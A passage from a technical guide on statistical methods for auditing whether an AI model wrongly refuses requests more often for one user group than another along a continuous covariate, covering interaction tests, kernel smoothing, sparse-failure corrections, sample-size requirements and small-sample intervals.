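p = Σ [1 − F_h(Q)] × B(h; q − 1, ½), summed over h = 1 to q − 1

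where F_h is the cumulative chi-square distribution with h degrees of freedom and B is the probability of h heads in q − 1 tosses of a fair coin. SAS applies the test to risk differences, but Held's *gailSimon*, a function for the statistical language R, accepts any estimates with standard errors, including log odds ratios.

In the three-band example, the low band adds 13.0 to the positive sum, the high band adds 13.0 to the negative sum, and the middle band adds nothing to either, so Q is 13.0 and p = 0.0005. With a tenth of the data, Q is 1.3 and p = 0.26. The 5% threshold for three bands is 4.23, so about a third of the original data would just reach it if the refusal rates stayed the same.

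Gayed's essay-scoring data give strong evidence of a reversal. The low and medium bands, where German writers have higher odds of an error, contribute 8.8 and 115.7 to one sum. The high band, where Japanese writers have higher odds, contributes 88.5 to the other. Q is the smaller sum, 88.5, and the p-value is far below one in a billion. By contrast, the age bands of Seshadri and colleagues all have odds ratios above 1, so Q is zero no matter how steeply the gap rises with age.

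*A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (Piantadosi and Gail, 1993) proposes a range test that uses only the most extreme estimate in each direction. It should do better when only one of many bands shows a reversal, whereas Gail and Simon's test, which uses sums, gains power when several bands share the less common direction.

Both tests require the auditor to fix the bands in advance, and opposite associations within a band can still cancel out. The auditor could instead use estimates from the kernel curve that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. With a Gaussian kernel and evenly spread users, the correlation between two estimates is about 0.37 when they are two bandwidths apart and about 0.05 when they are 3.5 bandwidths apart. In the worked example, the scores 22, 50 and 78 would be suitable. Treating all 69 whole-number scores as separate bands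 would count the same refusals many times.

### Kernel tests of no association

Geenens and Simar's tests avoid bands by adapting two classical tests to smoothed probabilities. At the worked point, half the users are in group B and 1.5% of all requests are refused. If group and refusal were independent there, the probability that a user is in group B and is refused would be 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.0075, but the smoothed estimate is 0.01.

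The *chi-square* statistic squares the difference between the observed and expected values in each cell, divides by the expected value and adds up the results. For the local table of 567 observations, it comes to 0.96. The *likelihood-ratio* statistic, which compares the logarithms of the same probabilities, comes to 0.98. In an ordinary table, either statistic would have to reach 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. Geenens and Simar combine such comparisons over the whole covariate range. Because the differences are squared, opposite gaps can't cancel, so the combined statistic counts a reversal as an association but doesn't distinguish it from a constant gap.

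Hui and Geenens's bootstrap version redraws the data from a population in which the hypothesis is true, as any bootstrap test must. To test for no association, it draws each user's cell from the product of the smoothed group share and the smoothed failure rate. The p-value is the share of redrawn samples whose statistic is at least as large as the original. In their simulations, the kernel tests' flexibility gave them an advantage over logistic regression.

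The same idea can test whether the association is constant, if the redrawn population has a common odds ratio other than 1. The pseudocode below, an adaptation for audits, tests either hypothesis. No published study appears to have evaluated it, so an auditor should first check its false-positive rate on simulated data.

```
INPUT: covariate X[k], group and outcome for users k = 1 to n
       bandwidth h, wider pilot bandwidth g, a grid of x values
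       s(x), the standard deviation of logOR(x) from the band algorithm
       OR0 = 1 to test "no association", or
             the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio to test "constant association"
```

statistic(curve):
    if testing "no association":  c = 0
    otherwise:  c = mean of curve(x), weighted by 1 / s(x)^2
    return the mean over the grid of ((curve(x) - c) / s(x))^2

observed = statistic(logOR)

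for each user k:
    share = smoothed share of group B at X[k], using bandwidth g
    rate  = smoothed failure rate at X[k], using bandwidth g
    find failure rates a (for A) and b (for B) such that
        their odds ratio is OR0 and share * b + (1 - share) * a = rate

for r = 1 to 1000:
    draw a new group for every user from share, then an outcome from a or b
    S[r] = statistic(log odds ratio curve from the new data, bandwidth h)

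OUTPUT: p = (1 + number of S[r] >= observed) / 1001
```

The redrawn users keep their covariate values, and both group B's share and the failure rate still vary with x. Each redrawn curve therefore contains most of the false association that a wide kernel window creates, so that association is less likely to cause a false positive.

### Differential item functioning

Researchers in educational testing have studied a closely related problem for decades. *Differential item functioning* (DIF) occurs when equally able people from two groups have different chances of giving a certain response to a test question (an item). For example, a mathematics question about cricket might be harder for pupils who have never seen a match. In an audit, the request corresponds to the item, the covariate to ability and the failure to a wrong answer. DIF is *uniform* when the same group is at a disadvantage at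 every level of ability. In *crossing* DIF, each group is at a disadvantage at some levels of ability, so the association reverses.

The Mantel-Haenszel test is a standard method for detecting DIF. Another is SIBTEST, which compares the two groups' chances of success among people matched on ability. *A Kernel-Smoothed Version of SIBTEST With Applications to Local DIF Inference* (Douglas, Stout and DiBello, 1996) replaces the matched cells with kernel smoothing. This version estimates DIF as a function of ability and tests for it locally and across the whole range.

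It also corrects for errors in measuring ability, which also affect an audit by language proficiency. Suppose a language test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in its scores reflects true proficiency, and the average score is 60 in group A and 40 in group B. People who score far from their group's average have, on average, a true proficiency closer to it than their score. A score of 50 therefore indicates a proficiency of about 52 in group A and 48 in group B. If the log odds of refusal fall by 0.035 per point, as in an earlier example, treating these users as equally proficient makes a true odds ratio of 1 appear as 1.15. Douglas and colleagues smooth over corrected estimates of ability instead of raw scores, and an auditor whose groups differ in average proficiency could do the same.

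Hladká and Martinková compare the two groups' smoothed response curves and measure the bandwidth in ranks within each group. With 200 people per group, a window in the middle of the range covers 37% to 50% of the group, depending on the setting. If abilities are distributed differently in the two groups, their windows can have different widths at the same ability, although the distributions were identical in Hladká and Martinková's simulations.

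Their statistic averages the weighted difference between the curves, W(x)[m̂₀(x) − m̂₁(x)], over all pairs of one person from each group, with x midway between the two people's abilities. With *fixed weights*, W(x) is 1 everywhere, so opposite gaps cancel. The weights that give the test the most power are proportional to the true difference between the curves divided by a variance. These weights change sign when the curves cross, so gaps in both directions add to the total. The true difference is unknown, so Hladká and Martinková also use *estimated weights*, which replace it with the difference between the smoothed curves. The statistic then becomes an average of squared differences.

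Squared differences are positive even when they are only noise. A normal distribution is an appropriate reference when the weights are chosen in advance, but when Hladká and Martinková used it for this statistic, they wrongly flagged 27.2% of items without DIF. To correct this, they fit one common curve to both groups, then redraw every response from it and recalculate the curves, weights and statistic 500 times. The p-value is the share of recalculated statistics that exceed the original.

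They simulated 20-item tests, with DIF in one item, taken by 50 to 400 people split equally between the groups, and repeated each condition 1,000 times. At a nominal level of 5%, the false-positive rates ranged from 5.0% to 6.0% for the bootstrap and reached 6.9% for fixed weights and logistic regression with 50 people. The table shows how often each method detected the item with DIF in samples of 400 people, at the middle of three bandwidths.

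| How the groups' curves differ | Fixed weights | Estimated weights with bootstrap | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel shift | 0.968 | 0.925 | 0.967 |
| One crossing, at average ability | 0.097 | 0.625 | 0.865 |
| Two crossings | 0.331 | 0.436 | 0.503 |

Fixed weights almost never detected the single crossing, because the gaps on either side of average ability cancelled out. Estimated weights with the bootstrap detected it far more often, but logistic regression with an interaction term had more power than the bootstrap test in all 30 combinations of sample size and type of DIF. When the curves crossed more than once, only the weights calculated from the true curves outperformed logistic regression, although the abstract says that the new approach does. For an audit of a few hundred users, these results favour logistic regression as a first test, with a kernel test as a check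 on its assumptions. Geenens suggested a similar use for the kernel estimates in 2007.

An average can miss a difference between groups, as in Hladká and Martinková's analysis of a verbal aggression questionnaire completed by 243 women and 73 men. In the item S2DoShout, respondents imagine missing a train because a clerk gave them faulty information, and say whether they would actually shout. The average difference between equally aggressive men and women is close to zero, with p-values from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on the bandwidth. The test with estimated weights gives p-values from 0.024 to 0.030. Together, these results suggest that women are more likely to shout at some levels of aggression and men at others.

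The evidence for that is modest. The questionnaire has 24 items, so testing each at the 5% level would flag about one by chance, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0021. Logistic regression gives 0.43 for the same item. The bootstrap p-values can also be unstable, which is another reason to fix the bandwidth in advance. For S1DoScold, the p-value is 0.136 at the widest bandwidth and 0.000 at the other two, though the statistic hardly changes.

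### Thin strata

Kernel windows and wide bands both compare users who differ somewhat in the covariate. *Multiscale Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel scanning*, which Kang and colleagues published in April 2026, reduces this problem by dividing the sample into very thin strata, with about ten observations each by default. For a binary group and outcome, the method then applies the ordinary Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test:

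M = Σ(observed − expected) / √(Σ variance)

Each sum is over the strata, and "observed" is the number of failures in group B. The expected number and the variance are calculated as if the stratum's failures were distributed at random among its users.

Suppose the 2,000 users in the worked example form 200 strata, each with five users from each group, and that the 30 refusals fall in different strata. If group made no difference, each refusal would be equally likely to come from either group, so each stratum with a refusal would have an expected count in B of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Strata without refusals contribute nothing. With 20 refusals in B and 10 in A, the numerator is 20 − 15 = 5, and M is 5/√7.5 = 1.83, with a p-value of 0.07. A single table of all 2,000 users gives z = 1.80, so dividing them into small strata loses almost no power.

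Strata of ten users also remove nearly all the confounding, because each covers only about half a point of the test score, compared with the kernel's bandwidth of 8 points. In the earlier example, differences in fluency within the kernel window biased the log odds ratio by 0.16. With these strata, the bias would be under 0.001.

Kang and colleagues explain that older methods that divide the covariate into strata have two conflicting requirements. As the sample grows, the strata must become narrower to limit confounding, but each must also contain more people to reveal an association. Thin strata avoid this conflict because the test's power depends on the number of strata rather than their size. With 20,000 users, the example would have 2,000 strata of ten and M would be about 5.8.

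Kang and colleagues cite a rule that the chi-square approximation for M² is accurate once the numerator could exceed 5 in either direction. With equal groups, this requires more than ten refusals in total. *Nearly exact tests of conditional independence and marginal homogeneity* (Kim and Agresti, 1997) discusses alternatives for sparser tables.

The main weakness for an audit is that the numerator adds positive and negative deviations, so opposite gaps cancel, as they do in the Mantel-Haenszel average. Kang and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that the association has only one direction. If log OR(x) never changes sign, the expected deviations all have the same sign, and their sum eventually exceeds the noise as the sample grows. Otherwise, the sum can stay near zero in a sample of any size.

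"Scanning" splits two continuous variables into smaller and smaller windows, tests each window separately and corrects for the number of tests. It does not solve this problem because group and failure are already binary, so an audit has only one window. An auditor who suspects a reversal could run the test separately in regions of the covariate fixed in advance, then apply Gail and Simon's test to the regional log odds ratios.

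Kang and colleagues used the method on Uber data to test whether longer estimated waits discourage people from requesting a ride at comparable prices. The p-value was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, which they consider unsurprising in such a large data set. The log odds ratio was −0.10, so the odds of a request were about 10% lower for the longer half of the waits than for the shorter half. In two windows covering only long waits, the log odds ratio was −0.18 (95% interval −0.25 to −0.10) and −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.06).

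They conclude that riders become more sensitive to waiting as waits get longer. The data do not firmly establish this, because the second interval includes −0.10, the windows overlap, and the difference in minutes between the two halves of a window may vary from one window to the next.

They also added one half to every cell, calculated a log odds ratio in each stratum, and plotted the results against the pricing variables to show how the association varied. This method would fail in an audit of rare refusals. In the example with 200 strata, 170 have no refusals and a log odds ratio of zero, so the average would be 0.065 instead of about 0.70. Kernel smoothing avoids the problem by pooling the counts before taking the logarithm.

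### What no test can guarantee

All these methods need the cell probabilities to change smoothly with x, or at least to vary little within a band. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that some such assumption is unavoidable. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) restates their theorem for continuous variables. Suppose a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% in large samples, uniformly over all populations in which two variables are independent given a third. Then its power in large samples is at most 5% against every population in which they are dependent given the third, so it does no better than rejecting at random.

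The reason is that a sample can't reveal what happens at finer and finer values of the covariate. In one population, a model might refuse group B more often than group A among people of the same age. In another, the tenth decimal place of a person's age might determine both the person's group and whether the model refuses. Group and refusal are independent given exact age in this second population, because exact age fixes both. If ages are recorded to two decimal places, the two populations could produce identical data. A test that allows for every possible population has to allow for the second one, even though it is absurd.

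Sutherland lists three situations in which valid and powerful tests exist, and each has a counterpart in an audit. If the covariate is discrete, such as age in whole years, the auditor can test within each value. The result then applies to people of the same recorded age, who may still differ by months. If a computer assigned group labels to requests at random, so that the auditor knows the probability of each group at every x, the auditor can redraw the labels and compare the results with the original data. This needs no smoothness assumption, but it tests only the effect of the label. For real users in logs, the auditor has to assume that group shares and failure rates change gradually with the covariate.

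Most tests used in practice have only *pointwise* validity, which is weaker than the uniform validity that Shah and Peters's theorem requires. In each population without an association, the false-positive rate approaches 5% or less as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all such populations. For example, the ordinary t-test for a mean is pointwise valid and eventually detects any nonzero mean in a population with finite variance, which no uniformly valid test can do. Until September 2026, nobody knew whether a conditional-independence test could do the equivalent.

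Sutherland proved that for any pointwise valid test at the 5% level, there is a population with a real association that the test detects in no more than, say, 5.1% of large samples. This is true even if the populations with an association must have smooth densities. Two earlier papers claimed results that contradict this, but their proofs were wrong.

Sutherland also found a pointwise valid test whose power in large samples exceeds 5% for every association and approaches 100% for associations stronger than a chosen threshold. The test estimates the strength of the association and rejects at random, with a probability that rises from 5% when the estimate is zero to 100% when it reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold as the sample grows would eventually let the test detect every association, but its false-positive rate would then approach 100% in some populations with no association.

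## When failures are few and groups are unequal

All the methods described so far need failures near x, and a model that wrongly refuses one request in 200 produces very few. No published work shows that the kernel estimator is reliable with so few. Hui and Geenens simulated groups and outcomes that split about evenly. By their formulas, the rarest of the four combinations of group and outcome held at least 6% of people over the range they evaluated. With equal groups and a refusal rate of 0.5%, each combination that includes a refusal holds 0.25%.

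Their theory does not answer this question either. It assumes that every cell probability stays above some positive floor, as a steady refusal rate of 0.5% does. But its formulas for bias and variance also treat the error in each estimated probability as small relative to the probability itself. For a rare cell, this relative error is about one divided by the square root of the expected local count. It is 28% in Hui and Geenens's samples of 250 people, which have about 13 local observations per cell at x = 0. In the worked example of 2,000 users, a refusal rate of 0.5% would give 1.4 local refusals per group and a relative error of 84%.

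### Windows without refusals

Suppose the window around x holds 500 equally weighted requests and the model refused none of them. The plug-in odds ratio is zero divided by zero. The amended estimator adds one half to each cell, so it still produces a number, but one that depends only on the group sizes.

| Local requests in A and B | Refusals | Amended odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
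| 250 and 250 | None | 1 | 0.02 to 51 |
| 450 and 50 | None | 8.9 | 0.18 to 450 |
| 50 and 450 | None | 0.11 | 0.002 to 5.7 |
| 450 and 50 | One, in A | 3.0 | 0.12 to 74 |

If a window contains no refusals and the groups are equal in size, the estimated odds ratio is 1, and an auditor who looks only at the curve could mistake this for evidence of fairness. If the true refusal rates were 0.2% in B and 0.1% in A, the window would contain no refusals 47% of the time. Over repeated samples, the estimated log odds ratio would average 0.23, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.25 instead of the true value of 2.

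If the model refuses none of 450 requests from group A and 50 from group B, the estimated odds ratio is 8.9, and its logarithm has a standard error of 2.0. Even if the only refusal is in group A, the estimate is 3.0, which suggests that B is worse off. If both groups had a true refusal rate of 0.5%, the estimated log odds ratio would average 0.93, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.5.

A change in the mix of users can produce a false reversal in the odds ratio. If B's share of users falls from 90% to 10% along the covariate and there are no refusals, the estimated odds ratio climbs from 0.11 to 8.9 and crosses 1 where the groups are equal in size. With a Gaussian kernel, the local refusal count is never exactly zero if the sample contains any refusals, but a refusal three bandwidths away adds only 0.016 to it.

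The intervals in the table are wide enough to show a careful reader how uncertain the estimates are, but a bootstrap can produce intervals that are too narrow. The multinomial-1 bootstrap redraws each user's outcome from a smoothed probability. Suppose refusals far from x give both groups a smoothed risk of 0.04% in the window, with 250 requests each. On average, a redrawn sample then has 0.1 refusals per group in the window. About 82% of the samples have no refusals in either group, and most of the others have one, so the interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 3. If the nearest refusals were further away and the smoothed risk were 0.005%, the interval would shrink to about 0.8 to 1.2. The interval therefore gets narrower as the data become less informative about refusals near x.

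### The intensive-care patients again

Hui and Geenens's example has this problem. Its 200 patients come from Baystate Medical Center in Springfield, Massachusetts, according to *The ICU Data*. A University of Auckland statistics exercise, *Assignment 4* (2005), lists every record. The odds ratio for death between emergency and elective admissions is 8.89 overall, but the estimated curve falls at young ages.

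The two elective patients who died were 70 and 75 years old. Only seven elective patients were under 50 (aged 18, 18, 19, 28, 46, 47 and 48), and all survived. Of the 52 emergency patients under 50, five died.

We would expect these numbers if the odds ratio were as high among the young as overall. An emergency death rate of 9.6% and an odds ratio of 8.89 imply an elective death rate of 1.2%, which gives all seven elective patients a 92% chance of surviving. With an odds ratio of 1, that chance would be 49%. The survivals therefore slightly favour a large odds ratio over an odds ratio of 1. But adding one half to each cell gives an estimate of only 1.7. With no deaths among seven elective patients, this estimate could reach 8.9 only if about 19 of the 52 emergency patients had died.

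The next table shows the amended estimator's results on the raw records, using a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 8 years. Hui and Geenens do not state their bandwidth, but this one gives a curve broadly similar to theirs. The "formula" interval is the amended estimator's large-sample interval.

| Age | Emergency: died, survived | Elective: died, survived | Odds ratio | Formula interval | Published bootstrap interval |
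|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.7, 31.5 | 0.00, 3.4 | 0.78 | 0.03 to 18 | 0.20 to 4.0 |
| 50 | 14.4, 40.8 | 0.07, 16.8 | 10.9 | 0.73 to 160 | 5.0 to 64 |
| 70 | 25.4, 51.7 | 2.6, 43.1 | 7.0 | 2.0 to 25 | 1.3 to 22 |

At age 70, where there are elective deaths nearby, the two intervals roughly agree. At 30 and 50, where there are almost none, the bootstrap interval is much narrower. The formula interval at 30 includes 8.89, so it is not evidence that the association is weaker there. At 50, the formula interval includes 1, although Hui and Geenens treat the association at that age as established.

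From age 50 to age 30, the estimated odds ratio drops by a factor of 14. Part of the drop comes from emergency patients' odds of death, which fall by a factor of 3.6. The remaining factor of 3.9 comes almost entirely from having fewer elective survivors near 30 than near 50. For the true odds ratio to fall, elective patients' odds of death would have to decline less steeply than emergency patients' odds. The data can't show whether they do, because no elective patient near either age died.

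The correction and the shortage of young elective patients therefore produce the fall at young ages. The data do not show that the odds ratio is constant either. With two elective deaths, the interaction test in Hui and Geenens's logistic regression (p = 0.622) would probably miss even a large change with age.

### How many failures are enough

An auditor can work out in advance how many failures a window needs. When failures are rare, almost all the uncertainty in a log odds ratio comes from the two failure counts, f_A and f_B. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a given odds ratio if

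1/f_A + 1/f_B = (ln OR / 2.80)²

where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% power. If the groups are equal in size and the odds ratio is 2, group B has about twice as many failures as A. The equation then gives 24.5 failures in A and 49 in B. Even for a single odds ratio from the whole sample, an audit therefore needs about 74 failures in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. With half as many, the chance is about 50%.

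At the centre of the worked example, the window was equivalent to 567 of the 2,000 users, or 28%. If the model wrongly refuses 0.5% of group A's requests, getting 24.5 refusals in the window takes 4,900 requests there, or about 17,000 requests from group A overall, and the same number from group B. The table gives the requests needed per group for other refusal rates and odds ratios.

| Refusal rate in A | Odds ratio 1.5 | Odds ratio 2 | Odds ratio 3 |
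|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 280,000 | 86,000 | 31,000 |
| 0.5% | 56,000 | 17,000 | 6,100 |
| 2% | 14,000 | 4,300 | 1,500 |

In the worked example, with 2,000 users and refusal rates of 2% and 1%, an auditor would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the gap at a score of 50.

These figures are for one value of x, chosen in advance. Using a simultaneous band, with a multiplier of 2.75 instead of 1.96, raises the requirement from 17,000 to about 28,000 per group. Showing that the odds ratio rises from 1 in one window to 2 in another takes about 40,000, because both estimates are uncertain. A reversal from 2 to 0.5 is easier to establish because the two log odds ratios are further apart, and each window needs only about 7% more failures than a test for a single gap.

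An audit needs more requests when the groups are unequal in size. If B makes up 10% of users, detecting an odds ratio of 2 at a base rate of 0.5% takes about 70,000 requests in total, compared with 35,000 for equal groups. It also takes fewer refusals to show that the smaller group is worse off than to show that the larger one is. If the groups had equal risks, two refusals would both come from B only 1% of the time, so two refusals from B and none from A are already statistically significant. If every refusal came from A, it would take 36 to show that A was worse off, because most refusals would come from the larger group even if the risks were equal.

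Sending the same request under both group labels can reduce the number of requests needed. In the earlier example, pairing halved the variance of the marginal log odds ratio, which would halve that number. Outcome-dependent sampling saves the work of recording users' traits, but the model still has to process enough requests to produce the failures.

### Corrections that allow for group size

The false odds ratio of 8.9 arises because one half is a much larger addition to 50 requests than to 450. In 2004, Sweeting and colleagues proposed a "treatment arm" correction for medical trials with unequal groups. In the version that StatsDirect's *Meta-analysis Options* describes, the amount added to each count of a group is proportional to the group's size, and the amounts for the two groups sum to 1. With 450 requests in A and 50 in B, the auditor would add 0.9 to both of A's cells and 0.1 to both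 of B's:

OR = (0.1 × 450.9) / (50.1 × 0.9) = 1

The standard error of the logarithm rises from 2.0 to 3.3, so the interval runs from 0.001 to about 700. If the model refused one request in A, the estimate would be 0.47 instead of 3.0, which is at least on the correct side of 1.

*Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* uses a version that adds the reciprocal of the other group's size, and reports that it performs better than adding one half, especially when the groups are unequal. The added amounts are in the same proportion but tiny, so the standard error in the example would be 22, too large for the estimate to be useful.

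Proportional corrections are more biased than the ordinary correction when failures are less scarce. Adding one half to a small count almost cancels the bias of its logarithm, but adding 0.1 does not. With 5 expected refusals in B and 45 in A, the proportional correction makes the odds ratio about 11% too low on average, while the ordinary one leaves it almost unbiased. The proportional correction is therefore useful mainly for checking whether an estimate depends on the choice of correction.

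That choice can change a conclusion. In *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, the benefit of heparin against non-fatal pulmonary embolism was statistically significant when the analysis left out trials in which nobody had an embolism, but not when it included them with the reciprocal correction. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* warns that a correction can outweigh the data, as it does in a window without refusals.

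*Firth's penalty*, a popular remedy for logistic regression with rare outcomes, multiplies the likelihood by a term that favours moderate probabilities, which keeps the estimates finite. It does not help within a single window, because for a two-by-two table it is the same as adding one half to each cell and would also give 8.9. It is more useful in a regression over the whole covariate range that models the log odds ratio as a straight line, because two numbers then describe the association and every failure helps to estimate them.

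In *Why add anything to nothing?*, Rücker and colleagues (2009) propose a measure that needs no correction, the *arcsine difference*, arcsin √r_B − arcsin √r_A, where r is the observed risk in each group. When both observed risks are zero, the difference is zero, which a reader could again mistake for fairness. Its usual interval is also too narrow here. With no refusals among 450 requests from group A and 50 from group B, the interval implies that B's risk is at most 2.1% if A's is zero. The Wilson interval, a standard method for a single proportion, allows a risk of up to 7.1% in B.

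### Borrowing from the rest of the range

A wider window contains more failures but smooths away more of the change the auditor is looking for, and sometimes there are too few failures to estimate a curve at any width. With refusal rates of 1% and 0.5%, the 2,000 users of the worked example would produce about 15 refusals, so estimating a single Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio would be more sensible than estimating a curve.

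Educational testing offers some evidence that smoothing helps in small samples. In *Small-Sample DIF Estimation Using Log-Linear Smoothing*, Puhan, Moses and colleagues (2007) smoothed the distributions of test scores before comparing two groups' answers to each question. For most questions, this made the estimates less variable and less biased, especially in small samples. But they smoothed the score distributions rather than the odds ratio, and wrong answers on tests are usually far more common than wrongful refusals.

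Chen and colleagues' two kernel estimators for "sparse data" use the Mantel-Haenszel estimating function. In work on that function, "sparse" usually means that the data consist of many small tables, such as matched pairs, rather than that failures are rare. Each table may hold only a few people even when the whole sample contains many failures. Such an estimator can avoid some of the confounding within a wide window, but it still needs failures in both groups. If every refusal near x comes from B, a Mantel-Haenszel ratio is infinite, and if there are none, it is undefined.

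*Hierarchical Bayesian models* make the borrowing explicit. They treat the odds ratios in different regions as draws from a common distribution and pull uncertain estimates toward its centre, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. In the simplest version, the pooled log odds ratio is

w × (local estimate) + (1 − w) × (overall estimate), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the local estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true log odds ratios between regions. For intensive-care patients aged 30, the local odds ratio is 0.78 and s is 1.6. If τ is 0.5, w is 0.09 and the pooled odds ratio is 7.2. If τ is 1, w is 0.28 and the pooled odds ratio is 4.5. Both seem more plausible than 0.78, but they come mostly from older patients and from the assumed value of τ. Data with two elective deaths can't reveal how much the odds ratio really varies with age.

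Evaluations of AI systems already use partial pooling. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two models on three question-answering tasks and uses a hierarchical model to stabilise the estimate for a task with few questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) analyses a trial in which novices attempted five tasks with either a language model or the internet. It fits some models that treat the tasks separately and others that pool them, and one of the pooled models performed best in cross-validation. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies partial pooling to repeated tests of one system, pooling across prompt templates when each has few trials.

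None of the three estimates a gap between user groups along a continuous covariate. An auditor could pool age bands in a similar way, which could make local estimates steadier where there are some failures. In a band without failures, the result would be close to the overall odds ratio by construction, so it could not show that the gap there resembles the gap elsewhere.

### Small-sample intervals in AI evaluation

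Auditors have further reason to distrust bootstrap intervals in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated language-model tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each type of interval contained the model's true accuracy. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). At 100 questions, it contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and it shrank to a point when a model got every answer right or every answer wrong. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy too rarely, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well.

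Arawjo (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using samples of 15 to 100. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than intended in nearly every case, and for paired yes-or-no outcomes, no version reached its intended coverage even with a sample of 100. Neither study tested the multinomial-1 bootstrap, which did better in Hui and Geenens's simulations of evenly split data.

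For an odds ratio, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval based on a uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The interval had excellent coverage when they compared two models tested on equal numbers of questions, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1. A refusal audit with unequal groups is very different. With no refusals among 450 requests from group A and 50 from group B, the method gives a median odds ratio of about 8.8 and a 90% probability that B has the higher refusal rate.

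The 90% comes from the prior assumption. The 450 answered requests in A are strong evidence that its refusal rate is low, but the 50 answered requests in B are much weaker evidence against the high rates that the prior makes likely for that group. A more realistic prior, with a mean refusal rate of 0.5%, would reduce the probability to 72%. An auditor who uses such a model should report how much the answer changes with the prior.

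The exact interval based on Fisher's test is a safer choice for nearly empty windows. It takes the total number of failures as given and includes the odds ratios that could plausibly have produced the observed split between the groups. Bowyer and colleagues note that it guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be too wide. In a window without failures, the interval runs from zero to infinity, whatever the group sizes. If all 10 refusals in a window come from group B and the groups are equal in size, it runs from 2.2 to infinity.

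### What to print

Arawjo's software, evalstats, withholds statistics when there are fewer than 15 observations, a limit only loosely informed by simulations. When refusals are rare, the minimum should apply to the number of refusals, because a window with 500 answered requests and no refusals would pass a minimum of 15 observations.

The auditor should plot the number of failures in each group beneath the curve. Exact intervals require whole numbers, so these should be unweighted counts of the failures within 1.77 bandwidths of x. That range holds about as many users as the effective local sample size m(x). The rule below determines what to plot above the counts.

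| Failures in the window | What the auditor prints |
|---|---|
| At least 5 in each group | The curve and its interval |
| Fewer than 5 in one group, but at least 6 in total | A gap in the curve and the exact interval |
| Fewer than 6 in total | A gap in the curve and an upper limit for each group's risk |

The thresholds are judgements, and no study has tested them. The amended estimate is almost unbiased when each group has at least two expected failures, so a minimum of five leaves a margin for chance. Six is the smallest total that could show a gap between groups of equal size, because the chance that all six failures come from the same group is 3%, compared with 6% for five. An auditor whose groups differ in size should recalculate that total. The auditor should fix the thresholds before seeing the outcomes and check them on simulated data with the audit's own failure rates and group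 shares.

The exact intervals matter because a blank could hide a severe gap. If the model refuses 30 requests in B and none in A, the odds ratio has no reliable point estimate, but the gap is beyond doubt. The upper limits matter because even a window without refusals contains information. With no refusals among 450 requests in A and 50 in B, the Wilson upper limits are 0.85% and 7.1%, so refusals in A are rare and the auditor needs more requests from B.

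With a bandwidth of 8 years, the rule would leave the entire curve for the intensive-care data blank, because no window can contain more than two elective deaths. Around age 30, there are four emergency deaths and no elective ones, so the auditor would print only the upper limits. Around age 50, there are 15 emergency deaths and again no elective ones. The exact interval for the odds ratio there starts at about 1.1 and has no upper bound, whereas the published bootstrap interval starts at 5.0.

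## Adjusting for other covariates and choosing a method

The curve OR(x) compares users who are matched only on x. Suppose x is age, and the model refuses 4% of medical requests and 1% of all others, whichever group the user belongs to. At age 30, the two groups ask medical questions equally often. At 70, medical questions make up 60% of group B's requests but only 20% of group A's. The refusal rates at 70 are then 2.8% in B and 1.6% in A, so the curve rises from 1 at age 30 to 1.77 at age 70, even though the model treats the groups identically on each topic. Differences in language or request length can distort the curve in the same way.

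As with proficiency, whether to adjust for topic depends on the question, since older members of group B really do get more refusals. Anything the auditor adjusts for, like the covariate itself, should be measured before the model responds. This rules out the length of the whole conversation.

*A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) defines an adjusted curve as the effect at each combination of covariates, averaged over the people who share a value of x. The paper uses differences in outcomes, but averaging log odds ratios in the same way gives an adjusted log OR(x). This curve still depends on the mix of requests at each x. If the odds ratio is 3 for medical requests and 1 for all others at every age, and the medical share rises from 20% to 60% between ages 30 and 70, the adjusted odds ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.93 only because the mix changes.

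### How quickly the data run out

The most direct adjustment is to smooth over several covariates at once, giving weight only to users who are close in all of them. In the worked example of 2,000 users, the window around a test score of 50 held as much information as 28% of the sample. The table extends this example to more covariates, assuming that each is independent of the others and has a window of the same relative width, with 1.5% of requests refused.

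| Covariates | Share of the sample in the window | Local observations | Local refusals | Width needed to keep 28% of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 567 | 8.5 | 28% of the range |
| 2 | 8% | 161 | 2.4 | 53% |
| 3 | 2% | 46 | 0.7 | 66% |

Statisticians call this the *curse of dimensionality*. With three covariates, the auditor would need about 25,000 users to get back to 8.5 local refusals, or windows that cover two thirds of each covariate's range. At the best bandwidth, halving the typical error takes about 6 times as many users with one covariate and 11 times as many with three. Correlated covariates require fewer users because the users cluster together. A categorical covariate such as topic needs no window, but ten topics would still divide the refusals among ten curves.

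### Regression models

Regression avoids the search for near-identical users by assuming how the other covariates affect failure. The simplest version is logistic regression with an interaction:

log odds of failure = β₀ + β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx + γz

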